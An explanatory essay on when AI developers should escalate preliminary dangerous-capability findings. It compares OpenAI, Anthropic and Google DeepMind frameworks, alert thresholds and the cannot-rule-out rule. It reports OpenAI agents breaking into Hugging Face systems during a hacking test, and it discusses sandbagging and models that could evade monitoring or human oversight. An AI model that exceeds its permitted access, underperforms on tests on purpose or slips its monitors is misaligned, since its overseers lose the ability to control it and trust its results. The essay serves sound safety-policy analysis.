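# When to escalate a dangerous-capability finding before it is confirmed

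## What it means to escalate a finding before it is confirmed

AI companies test their most capable models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. These tests often produce a worrying result before anyone can confirm it, and the company must then choose between acting at once and testing further. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is an example of acting at once. On August 7, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the highest danger level in the company's safety rules.

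OpenAI calls that level Critical. It is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that a company has said will require stronger safeguards. A model reaches Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. In early August, OpenAI had a preliminary finding, which is an early test result or expert judgement suggesting that a model may have reached a threshold. Confirmation, the company's settled judgement after fuller testing, came on September 1 in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Escalating a finding means passing it to people with the power to act on it, or taking the protective steps it calls for. The dispute is over how much of that should happen between the preliminary finding in early August and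 the confirmation on September 1.

### The rules companies set for themselves

Companies publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks. These documents list the dangerous abilities a developer will test its most advanced ("frontier") models for, and the protections it will add if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Nine define capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development.

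*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal framework as an if-then rule. If a measure of risk reaches a given level, protections must reach a matching level, and the company should pause if it cannot manage that. Lawmakers have begun to rely on these frameworks. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply one to regulators, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework.

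A company can apply an if-then rule cleanly only when it knows whether the "if" condition is met. With a preliminary finding it doesn't know, and most companies have kept a lot of discretion over what to do in that case. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development.

### How a company looks for a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do a specific harmful thing, or a harmless task that demands the same skill. The form that requires the fewest resources is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored by software. For hacking, the tasks are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a purpose-built system and retrieve hidden text. For biology, they may be questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, with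 the model's scores compared to those of human experts. Testers run the set several times with varied prompts and compare the results with those of earlier models. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, a comparison based mostly on such benchmarks takes days. Benchmark results are only loosely linked to real harm, because a capture-the-flag exercise tests one task apart from everything else an attacker would have to do.

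In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. They often work with a version of the model that the company has trained to refuse very little, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. A red team can produce evidence that a benchmark score cannot. For example, a working break-in to a well-protected browser shows that the model can do at least that much. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that assessments this deep take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results need following up.

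A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a dangerous task. Researchers randomly assign novices to two groups, one with the model and one with only ordinary resources such as web search, and give both the same safe stand-in for the task. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. If 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 6 of 40 without it (invented figures), the uplift is 15 percentage points, though with groups that small, the gap could still be due to chance. Uplift studies come closest to showing whether a model would help someone cause harm, but they are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge risk across the field, instead of for every new model.

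So the earliest evidence tends to prove the least. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has. Textbook virology questions work roughly this way. A model that fails them is unlikely to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but a model that answers them all may still be of little use in the laboratory. Once a new model does well on every test of this kind, the company no longer has grounds for calling it safe, but the results don't prove that it is dangerous.

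"We cannot rule it out" accurately describes an unconfirmed finding. Under the cannot-rule-out rule, a company treats a model as over the threshold unless testing shows that it is below. OpenAI reports having applied this rule to some models. Such uncertainty may be getting more common. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

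### From first signal to working safeguards

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers first run automated benchmarks on a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. The company sets in advance a score for each benchmark that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Some companies deliberately set this score low, so that a model reaches it before the capability threshold. The score is then an alert threshold, and the difference in capability between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. Google DeepMind (2024) built its first framework on this idea and planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model crossed a capability threshold.

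When a score passes the line, OpenAI's testers escalate the finding internally by sending a write-up of the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The panel can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and outside evaluators. With or without further tests, the company confirms or dismisses the finding by weighing all the evidence, including the soundness of the tests, rather than relying on a single score.

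Safeguards are the last stage in the outline. Staff identify the ways the harm could happen, choose protections against each, test whether they work and submit a second report to the panel. The stages can overlap, because OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal determination.

Lead time is the time between escalation and the moment when safeguards must be working. An invented schedule shows where it sits:

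| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Benchmark scores on a checkpoint pass the alert threshold |
| 2 | Testers report to the internal panel |
| 3–19 | Experts and outside evaluators test the model further |
| 20 | The company confirms that the model is over the capability threshold |
| 45 | Planned public release |

Suppose the safeguards take 30 days to build and test. If the company starts on day 2, it has a lead time of 43 days and finishes on day 32. If it waits for confirmation on day 20, it has a lead time of 25 days and finishes on day 50, five days after release. The company escalates in time only if the lead time is at least as long as the safeguards take to build and test.

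The company in this example can easily delay the release by five days, but delay only helps with dangers that begin at release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access to the model, whereas a model that takes unexpected actions by itself, or that a capable adversary could steal, may be dangerous while still in the lab. OpenAI accordingly requires safeguards during development for models at its Critical level. For these dangers, the deadline is the day the model acquires the capability. If the checkpoint tested on day 0 already has it, the lead time is zero or negative no matter when the company escalates. The most the company can do quickly is put interim safeguards in place, which are fast, reversible protections that stay until the full ones are ready or prove unnecessary.

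Training can push a model over the capability threshold between two checkpoints, before anyone has run a test, or while experts are still examining an older version. A model the company has cleared can still cross the threshold later, without further training, if users find better tools or prompts for it. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

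People can also disagree about whether a model has already passed the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several safety experts argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the models involved appeared to have reached the Critical level. Two weeks later, OpenAI maintained that it had assessed its models before Astra at High, one level below Critical.

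### Telling, tightening and pausing

Escalating a finding can mean telling someone about it, tightening security or access, or pausing work. Tightening security or access might involve cutting a model's connection to the internet, limiting which staff can use it or monitoring what it does. Pausing is the most drastic step and can mean stopping a training run or holding back a release. Because these steps differ so much in severity, two people who disagree about whether to escalate early may simply have different steps in mind.

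In its August announcement, OpenAI informed the public and promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing. It also tightened network restrictions, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that some of these activities had met the requirements but many were still on hold.

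These acts differ in how easily a company can undo them. A private warning to a chief executive causes little disruption, and a later message can correct it. A public warning is harder to take back. Extra monitoring slows work until someone switches it off. A pause is the most disruptive while it lasts, and whether it makes the world safer depends partly on what competitors do in the meantime.

A finding can be escalated to a company's safety lead, its chief executive or board, outside testers, governments or the public. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety lead is a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides jointly with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate. The two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At OpenAI, an advisory panel makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides,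 and the board can reverse the decision. The people who run the tests usually do not make the decision. The Frontier Model Forum favours this separation because it shields technical judgements from project pressure, but it also adds a step between the first signal and anyone with the authority to respond.

At other companies the route is harder to trace. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on whether they provide for a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was zero. They also found that, for most companies, it was unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. A finding also need not pass through the whole list in order. OpenAI told the public within about a day of reaching its own conclusion, before outside testing had determined Astra's capabilities.

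### False alarms and late alarms

A company can make two mistakes when it escalates a finding. It can raise a false alarm, over a model that turns out to be below the threshold, or a late alarm, which leaves too little time for safeguards to be ready when they are needed. These are not exact opposites, because an alarm can be correct about the model and still be late.

OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall". Here, precision is the share of alarms that are justified, and recall is the share of models over the capability threshold that set off an alarm. If 4 of 20 models are over the capability threshold, a low alert threshold might lead the company to flag 10 models, including all 4 dangerous ones. Recall would be 100%, but precision would be only 40%, with six false alarms. With a higher alert threshold, the company might flag 4 models, of which 3 are dangerous, so precision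 and recall would both be 75%. There would be only one false alarm, but the company would miss one dangerous model.

Moving the threshold for escalation makes either false alarms or late alarms less likely, but makes the other more likely. Only a better test, one that clearly separates dangerous models from the rest, reduces both. More testing of the same model can also give a clearer result, but it uses up lead time. A company that waits for that result accepts a greater chance of a late alarm in exchange for fewer false ones.

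Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed capability depends on what the company does in response to the alarm. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may prefer to send too many models for deeper assessment, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests. That reasoning is persuasive when a false alarm leads to two weeks of red-teaming, but it doesn't automatically extend to halting a training run or issuing a public warning. The company will also be unable to confirm or dismiss some findings, so it can't classify those alarms as true or false.

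There are three broad positions on how to respond to a preliminary finding. Some favour escalating early because safeguards take time to build and the model may already be over the threshold. Others would wait for stronger evidence because first results are uncertain and the heavier responses have significant drawbacks, especially if, as Anthropic argues about pausing alone, a developer that stops may let those with the weakest protections set the pace. A third group would start with measures that are easy to adopt and reverse, then add more burdensome ones as the evidence gets stronger.

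## The case for escalating early

One reason to act on a preliminary finding is that waiting could lead to a loss the company can't undo. Suppose first tests suggest that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, and the company locks the model down while experts investigate. If the experts clear it, the company lifts the restrictions and has lost a few weeks of work. If the company instead leaves the model as it was and someone steals a copy in those weeks, the experts' answer makes little difference, because nobody can recall the copy. The thief has the model's weights, the numbers from training that make the model work. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), someone with the weights may also be able to remove the developer's safeguards.

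OpenAI uses irreversibility to decide which dangers its thresholds should cover. Under its Preparedness Framework, it closely tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or have no feasible remedy. The harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

With stakes that large, even a weak finding can justify some action. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is over the threshold. If it is, a month without extra protection carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200 billion disaster that the protection would have prevented. The expected loss from waiting a month is 0.1 × 0.001 × $200 billion, or $20 million, so any protective step that costs less than that is worth taking before the finding is confirmed. The loss is this high because the damage is irreversible.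 If the company could repair most of it afterwards, the expected loss from waiting would be much smaller.

The same calculation limits the argument. If halting a training run cost $500 million, the cost would exceed the expected benefit on these figures even if the finding were certain. Nobody has a good estimate for the 1 in 1,000 figure, either.

The case for escalating early is also stronger for some dangerous capabilities than for others. Google DeepMind stresses how hard it is to build defences against certain biological and chemical threats. For hacking, it argues against the costliest security measures, because automated defences and social adaptation could reduce the effects of a stolen model. That would make the case for early escalation weaker for a model like Astra than for one that helps with pathogens. OpenAI partly answers this by arguing that a model that is good enough at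 hacking, and can work alone for long periods, might get around the isolation and monitoring that the company relies on to manage every other danger. This argument is persuasive for models that act on their own, but less so for a model that only assists human hackers.

### Why proof may come too late

Protecting a dangerous model takes time, even for a company that fully intends to do it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped all research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then reviewed these workloads one by one to decide which could resume. They isolated untrusted code more strictly, cut risky workloads off from the internet and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit. They also expanded a monitoring system that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity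 it covers. In mid-August, the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold.

Some of this work applied specifically to Astra, including the extra monitoring that OpenAI required from August 7. If OpenAI had waited for the confirmation on September 1, Astra could have gone another 25 days without that monitoring.

Testers may also never get clear confirmation. When a model fails a test, they know only that it failed under those conditions. They may have prompted it badly, given it poor tools or set a faulty task. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. These all contribute to the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what a skilled user could draw out. Google DeepMind argues for conservative tests because outsiders may put much more effort into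 drawing out dangerous capabilities than the company puts into assessing them.

Some dangers cannot be fully tested without causing the disaster. No responsible tester will let a novice finish a biological weapon to find out whether the model helped, so anyone who insists on conclusive proof is asking for evidence that testers cannot supply. OpenAI accepts that, for new kinds of severe harm, it may need significant safeguards against events that have never happened.

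### Anthropic's cannot-rule-out rule

Anthropic wrote this reasoning into version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025 and which the company has since replaced. Under that version, all of Anthropic's models had to meet the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) Standard, a baseline whose security was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. Models that crossed a capability threshold needed stricter protection. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model with that ability needed the ASL-3 Standard, which protected against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft of the weights by most attackers short of a state specifically targeting the company.

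The procedure began with a preliminary assessment, used only to decide whether a model needed full testing. Full testing was required if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have gone through it. One way to qualify was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with gains in algorithmic efficiency. After such an increase, the new model performs as well as the old one would have if Anthropic had trained it with four times the computation. Doubling both the computation and the efficiency of the algorithms would be enough.

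The other trigger for full testing was elapsed time. Better prompts, better tools and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can make an existing model more capable. Anthropic could not measure these gains precisely, so it required full testing once six calendar months' worth had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order full testing at any time.

Neither trigger required any sign of danger. Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully tested, so small increases in effective compute added up. After three successive models, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, the total increase would pass the fourfold mark (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 4.1).

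In the comprehensive assessment that followed, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely accessible techniques for improving it made surprising advances. This involved four showings:

1. Anthropic had to map the likeliest and most damaging routes to harm, and make a compelling case that it had not overlooked another serious one.
2. Its tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and testers had to check that a flaw in the test did not explain a poor result.
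3. Researchers had to try to get useful help from the model and fail, with enough resources to judge what a realistic attacker could achieve. They had to use versions without the safety training that might hide its abilities.
4. Staff had to forecast, informally, how much further training and better elicitation would improve the results before the next full round of tests.

Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of the trigger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough. If it wasn't, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards, using interim measures if it couldn't do so immediately. It would also run a follow-up assessment to check that the model did not need ASL-4, and pause training of any model at least as capable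 until it had ASL-3 security in place.

Anthropic's policy shifted the burden of proof. Under an ordinary if-then rule, a company that learns nothing from a month of testing carries on as before, whereas under Anthropic's policy the same result led to stronger safeguards, which gave the company a reason to invest in better tests.

However, the rule was less early than it may appear. The assessment procedure called for no extra protection during testing, which was meant to take a month but could run longer. Terms such as "compelling case" also gave the two executives wide discretion over how much proof was enough.

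### When the doubt does not go away

The main objection to the cannot-rule-out rule is that it can trigger indefinitely. Anthropic warned that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. Once models are too capable for the simple tests that used to clear them, every new one may trigger the rule, which would then no longer help decision-makers tell worrying models from ordinary ones.

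How serious this is depends on what the alarm triggers. If it triggers safeguards that already exist, a company can probably tolerate a permanent alarm. OpenAI expects that most releases may need few new safeguards, because many carry over from earlier models. Maintaining safeguards still takes staff. Anthropic estimated that ASL-3 security would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. But the first alarm adds more work than later ones.

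The objection is much stronger at the next level up. The follow-up assessment also required Anthropic to show that a model had not reached the higher thresholds, and version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy did not yet specify what ASL-4 safeguards would involve. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar gap, and it requires the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a company applied the cannot-rule-out rule there, it could halt development for a very long time only because its tests had failed to rule out a danger. The rule seems best suited to thresholds for which the company already has the safeguards or knows how to build them.

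### What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI's written commitment is weaker than Anthropic's was. The latest published version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has no clause for cases where a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out. It commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards early only once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. A model with a 20% chance of being over the threshold would not obviously qualify. If a model's automated test results stay below the scores that OpenAI set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is under the threshold and recommend nothing further.

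Some provisions favour early action. OpenAI calls for "extreme caution" with models that have reached the Critical level and those it forecasts will reach it. It can choose a checkpoint to test during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Its advisory group can also fast-track a report when a risk develops quickly. All of these provisions depend on someone at the company first judging that there is a problem.

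In practice, OpenAI has gone further than this. Its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but reports that OpenAI has applied the cannot-rule-out rule "even in the absence of direct evidence". OpenAI gives this as an example of a safety margin and does not promise to do the same next time. Its August announcement about Astra followed the same reasoning, although in that case there was direct evidence of a large advance in hacking ability.

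According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. It has since taken on more of the burden of proof in other parts of its work. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the flag is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This applies the cannot-rule-out rule to what a model is doing at the time, with a much shorter deadline.

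In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this standard as aspirational. If it became binding, a developer would have to make its case before continuing each run, whether or not a test had raised concern.

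### An alarm set below the danger level

Google DeepMind relies mainly on a different rule: it sets an alert threshold below each of its capability thresholds (Critical Capability Levels), with a safety buffer between them. If its assessment indicates that a model has not reached any level of concern, the company treats the risk as acceptable. The burden of proof is therefore roughly unchanged, and the early warning comes from the lower alert threshold.

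The company measures how close a model is to a critical level with early warning evaluations, which test specific routes to harm. Testers try to give the model suitable scaffolding (software that helps it plan and use tools) and extra computing power, so the results also cover the systems people are likely to build with it. The alert threshold is meant to catch models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, so a model can set off the alert even if it is safe today.

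The required width of the buffer depends on how long the company goes between full assessments. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. In between, it runs lighter checks after each round of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour and skills.

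When progress speeds up, a buffer that used to be wide enough can become too narrow. Google DeepMind may then run the early warning evaluations more often or adjust the alert thresholds. If models start to gain in three months what used to take them six, for example, the company could test twice as often or lower the alert threshold so that a model reaches it sooner.

Once a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. Most plans centre on stronger security and on safeguards against misuse. The company sets the alert threshold below the critical level so that it has time to apply these measures before the model reaches that level.

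Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) tied alert thresholds to the company's early warning evaluations, though for AI research it could also use evidence of its own progress. Under the current version, from April 2026, the thresholds can draw on expert assessments and other information in every field. This makes the company less likely to miss a warning when test scores are misleading, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to reconstruct why an alert was raised. The 2026 version also narrows the conditions for reassessing a later version of a model. Under the 2025 rules, a material increase in performance was enough by itself. If full assessments become less frequent as a result, the buffer has to cover more growth in capability between them.

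Google DeepMind also changed what it may do when an alert proves premature. In 2025, if a model set off an alert but was still quite far from the critical level, the company could add assessments to detect when the model needed stronger safeguards. Now, if the company also judges the risk acceptable, it may change the alert threshold instead. This could be sensible if the old threshold turned out to measure the wrong thing, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the change was justified or just convenient for the company.

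The most visible addition is a set of Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical ones. They cover significant but not severe harm and call for proportionate safeguards. A model at a tracked level already poses some risk, whereas an alert is a warning about what may come next. So far, Google DeepMind has defined tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for models that might evade human oversight, but not for hacking.

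### How the two rules treat the same model

Suppose a company could score a dangerous capability from 0 to 100, with the capability threshold at 80 and an alert threshold at 60 (all figures here are invented). For each model, it has a best estimate and a range of plausible scores. The alert depends on the best estimate, while the cannot-rule-out rule depends on the top of the range.

| Model | Best estimate | Plausible range | Cannot-rule-out rule | Alert threshold |
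|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 10–85 | Treat as over the threshold | No alert |
| B | 65 | 60–70 | Treat as below the threshold | Alert |
| C | 70 | 55–85 | Treat as over the threshold | Alert |

A company may know very little about one model, perhaps because it has no good tests for the dangerous capability. An alert threshold offers no protection in this case, because the company's best estimate doesn't look alarming. Another model may be well understood and clearly below the capability threshold, but its next version might cross it. If the company escalates only when it cannot rule out the capability, it would be unprepared for that version.

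The actual policies mix the two approaches. Anthropic included headroom in its assessment, in case someone stole or modified a model in the months after testing. For its thresholds on automated AI research, it also watched for an earlier milestone, the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached that milestone. Google DeepMind built the cannot-rule-out rule into its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when it is capable enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

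A company that applied both rules in full would respond to all three models in the table. It would also raise more false alarms than it would with either rule alone, so combining them makes most sense when the first response takes little time and effort.

### A forecast that nobody can check

An alert threshold is only as reliable as the forecast behind it. To set the buffer, Google DeepMind has to estimate how much more capable its models will become before the next full assessment. Its description of the process doesn't give the alert scores, the buffer's width or a method for calculating that width, so outsiders can't tell whether the buffer is wide enough.

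The company can check the forecast only in hindsight, and the results would be hard to interpret. If a model reached a critical level without first setting off an alert, the buffer was too narrow, but the company would learn this too late. If a model set off the alert and its successors stayed below the critical level, the buffer may have been too wide, or progress may have slowed for a while. With only a few new frontier models a year, it would take a long time to tell which explanation was right.

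Anthropic's rule had the same problem, because its fourth showing was also a forecast. The company admitted that estimating the effect of future improvements was "very difficult given the state of research today". It called its forecasts informal and hoped to improve them enough to rely on them for judgements about risk, which suggests that it could not yet do so.

A bad forecast has different effects under each rule. If Google DeepMind underestimates future progress, no alert prompts the company to act. Under the cannot-rule-out rule, doubts about the forecast should count against the model and lead to stronger safeguards. This advantage was partly theoretical in version 2.2, because Anthropic required its staff to make a forecast but set no standard for its accuracy.

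Companies could rely less on forecasts by testing more often, or by using triggers that are easy to verify. Anthropic's six-month rule was crude, but anyone who knew the date of the last full assessment could tell when the next one was due. A company with alert thresholds could make its approach easier to verify by publishing them in advance, along with the progress it expects before the next assessment. Outsiders still could not check the forecast when it mattered most, but over several models they could see whether the company's forecasts tended to be too high or too low, and by how much.

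## The case for waiting for stronger evidence

People who favour waiting usually accept more testing but object to drastic steps before the results are in. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broad case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, and argue that drastic measures to control a superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to develop like earlier technologies. Bommasani and colleagues take a milder view in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). They want scientific evidence to guide AI policy, but also want governments to use policy to generate that evidence.

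The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment backed by 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. A company with a preliminary finding faces a milder version of this dilemma because it can lift most of its own restrictions much faster than a legislature can repeal a law.

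*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that calls for more evidence are often less neutral than they look. Such calls helped to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s. A high standard of proof also leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because researchers can document familiar harms more easily than unprecedented ones. The paper recommends starting with rules that bring evidence to light, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Its argument is especially strong for dangerous-capability tests, because the company that would have to pay for stronger safeguards also runs many of the tests and decides when the evidence is sufficient.

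### When more testing does not settle the question

Waiting makes sense only if better evidence arrives in time to be useful. Anthropic's experience testing its models for biological weapons risk suggests it may not. By early 2026, the models passed most of the company's quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong case that the risk was either low or high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

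Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, recounts in his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that insisted on such evidence before adding the safeguards would have gone without them for all of that time.

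Anthropic has also set a threshold for stricter safeguards too low. The first version of its policy, from 2023, called for these safeguards, known as ASL-3, once a model could replicate and adapt autonomously, which roughly means copying itself and surviving without human help. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not require ASL-3. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt further testing and faster preparation, according to the change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If a model had reached that level in the first year, Anthropic would have taken on a burden that it later judged unnecessary.

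The threshold for automated AI research has been just as hard to define, and Anthropic changed its definition in February, April and July 2026. Anthropic now considers the threshold crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. A company that relies on observing this increase would confirm the capability only after progress had accelerated.

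Speed can also make the tests worse. Anthropic originally required full testing every three months, and found that testing so often was lowering the quality of the tests. Some evaluations left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, and Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This is a good reason to give testers more time, but not to leave a model unprotected while they work, because tests with these flaws are more likely to miss a danger than to produce a false alarm.

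### A warning that nobody believes

Anthropic planned to adopt stronger safeguards when it reached a capability threshold, and hoped to use its evidence to persuade governments and other companies to do the same. When the results were ambiguous, Anthropic still adopted the safeguards, but its uncertainty gave it only a "weak external case" for action across the industry.

Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet convince a broad audience that it is high. He expects companies to stay there for a long time. If Anthropic paused alone during that period, he thinks most people would see it as "crying wolf". The company would look deluded, and its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

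Some critics already treat company warnings as self-promotion or lobbying. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model to automate much of an espionage campaign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed US senator that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour established companies. If a report of an actual attack gets this response, critics will find it even easier to dismiss a finding the company itself cannot confirm.

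Others reply that companies help to create the political climate they complain about. One commenter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that frontier developers have a responsibility to build political will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies releasing the model would not get the same reaction.

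Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could someday be the best way to sound the alarm. He opposes committing to one in advance because its effect would depend on the political situation and how persuasive the evidence was. His worry about crying wolf is reasonable for pauses and public announcements, but it applies much less to a confidential report to a regulator, which does not affect public trust.

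### What restrictions cost

Karnofsky's account of the ASL-3 safeguards shows how much work a restriction can involve. Anthropic had to build classifiers, which are programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, into the systems that serve its customers. Staff had to keep the classifiers running cheaply, handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, and decide which customers to exempt. They also had to get outside companies that offer Anthropic's models to run the same protections. Karnofsky believes the policy made the models much harder to misuse, but he is "pretty uncertain" that the result was worth the effort.

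The policy focused security work on preventing theft of the model weights, particularly by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems. Karnofsky worries that this drew effort away from less glamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. Such diversions matter even to someone who cares only about safety, since the same people often have to do both kinds of work. Anthropic judges ASL-3 more favourably overall and describes the costs as reasonable.

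The next level would have been far more demanding. Most readers of the old policy thought it would eventually require Anthropic to protect its weights against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection that quickly without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar.

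This prospect also put pressure on the people assessing the models, because if they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked these capabilities, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. Williams and Freund also think the old policy created a perverse incentive. If the required response is severe enough, an automatic trigger can make testers reluctant to report that a model has reached the threshold, even though the trigger is meant to make the company respond sooner.

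### Stopping alone

In the policy itself, Anthropic attributes the change mainly to a collective action problem, in which no company can achieve alone what all of them could achieve together. The overall danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, it loses influence over the technology and may no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models.

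Suppose a careful company's next model carries a 1% chance of disaster and a rival's carries 3%, for a total of about 4% (all figures here are invented). If the careful company stops and the rival behaves as before, the total falls to 3%. But if the rival gains customers and researchers, speeds up and takes more risks, its risk might rise to 5%, and the pause would make the world less safe. Whether a pause reduces the risk depends on how the rival reacts, and neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky measures that.

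The worry dates back to at least 2023, when METR first proposed policies like Anthropic's and suggested that developers might sometimes continue despite the danger if others were rushing ahead. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with a high standard that it might lower if others fell short, but under version 3.0 it starts with a lower standard, which it will raise if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

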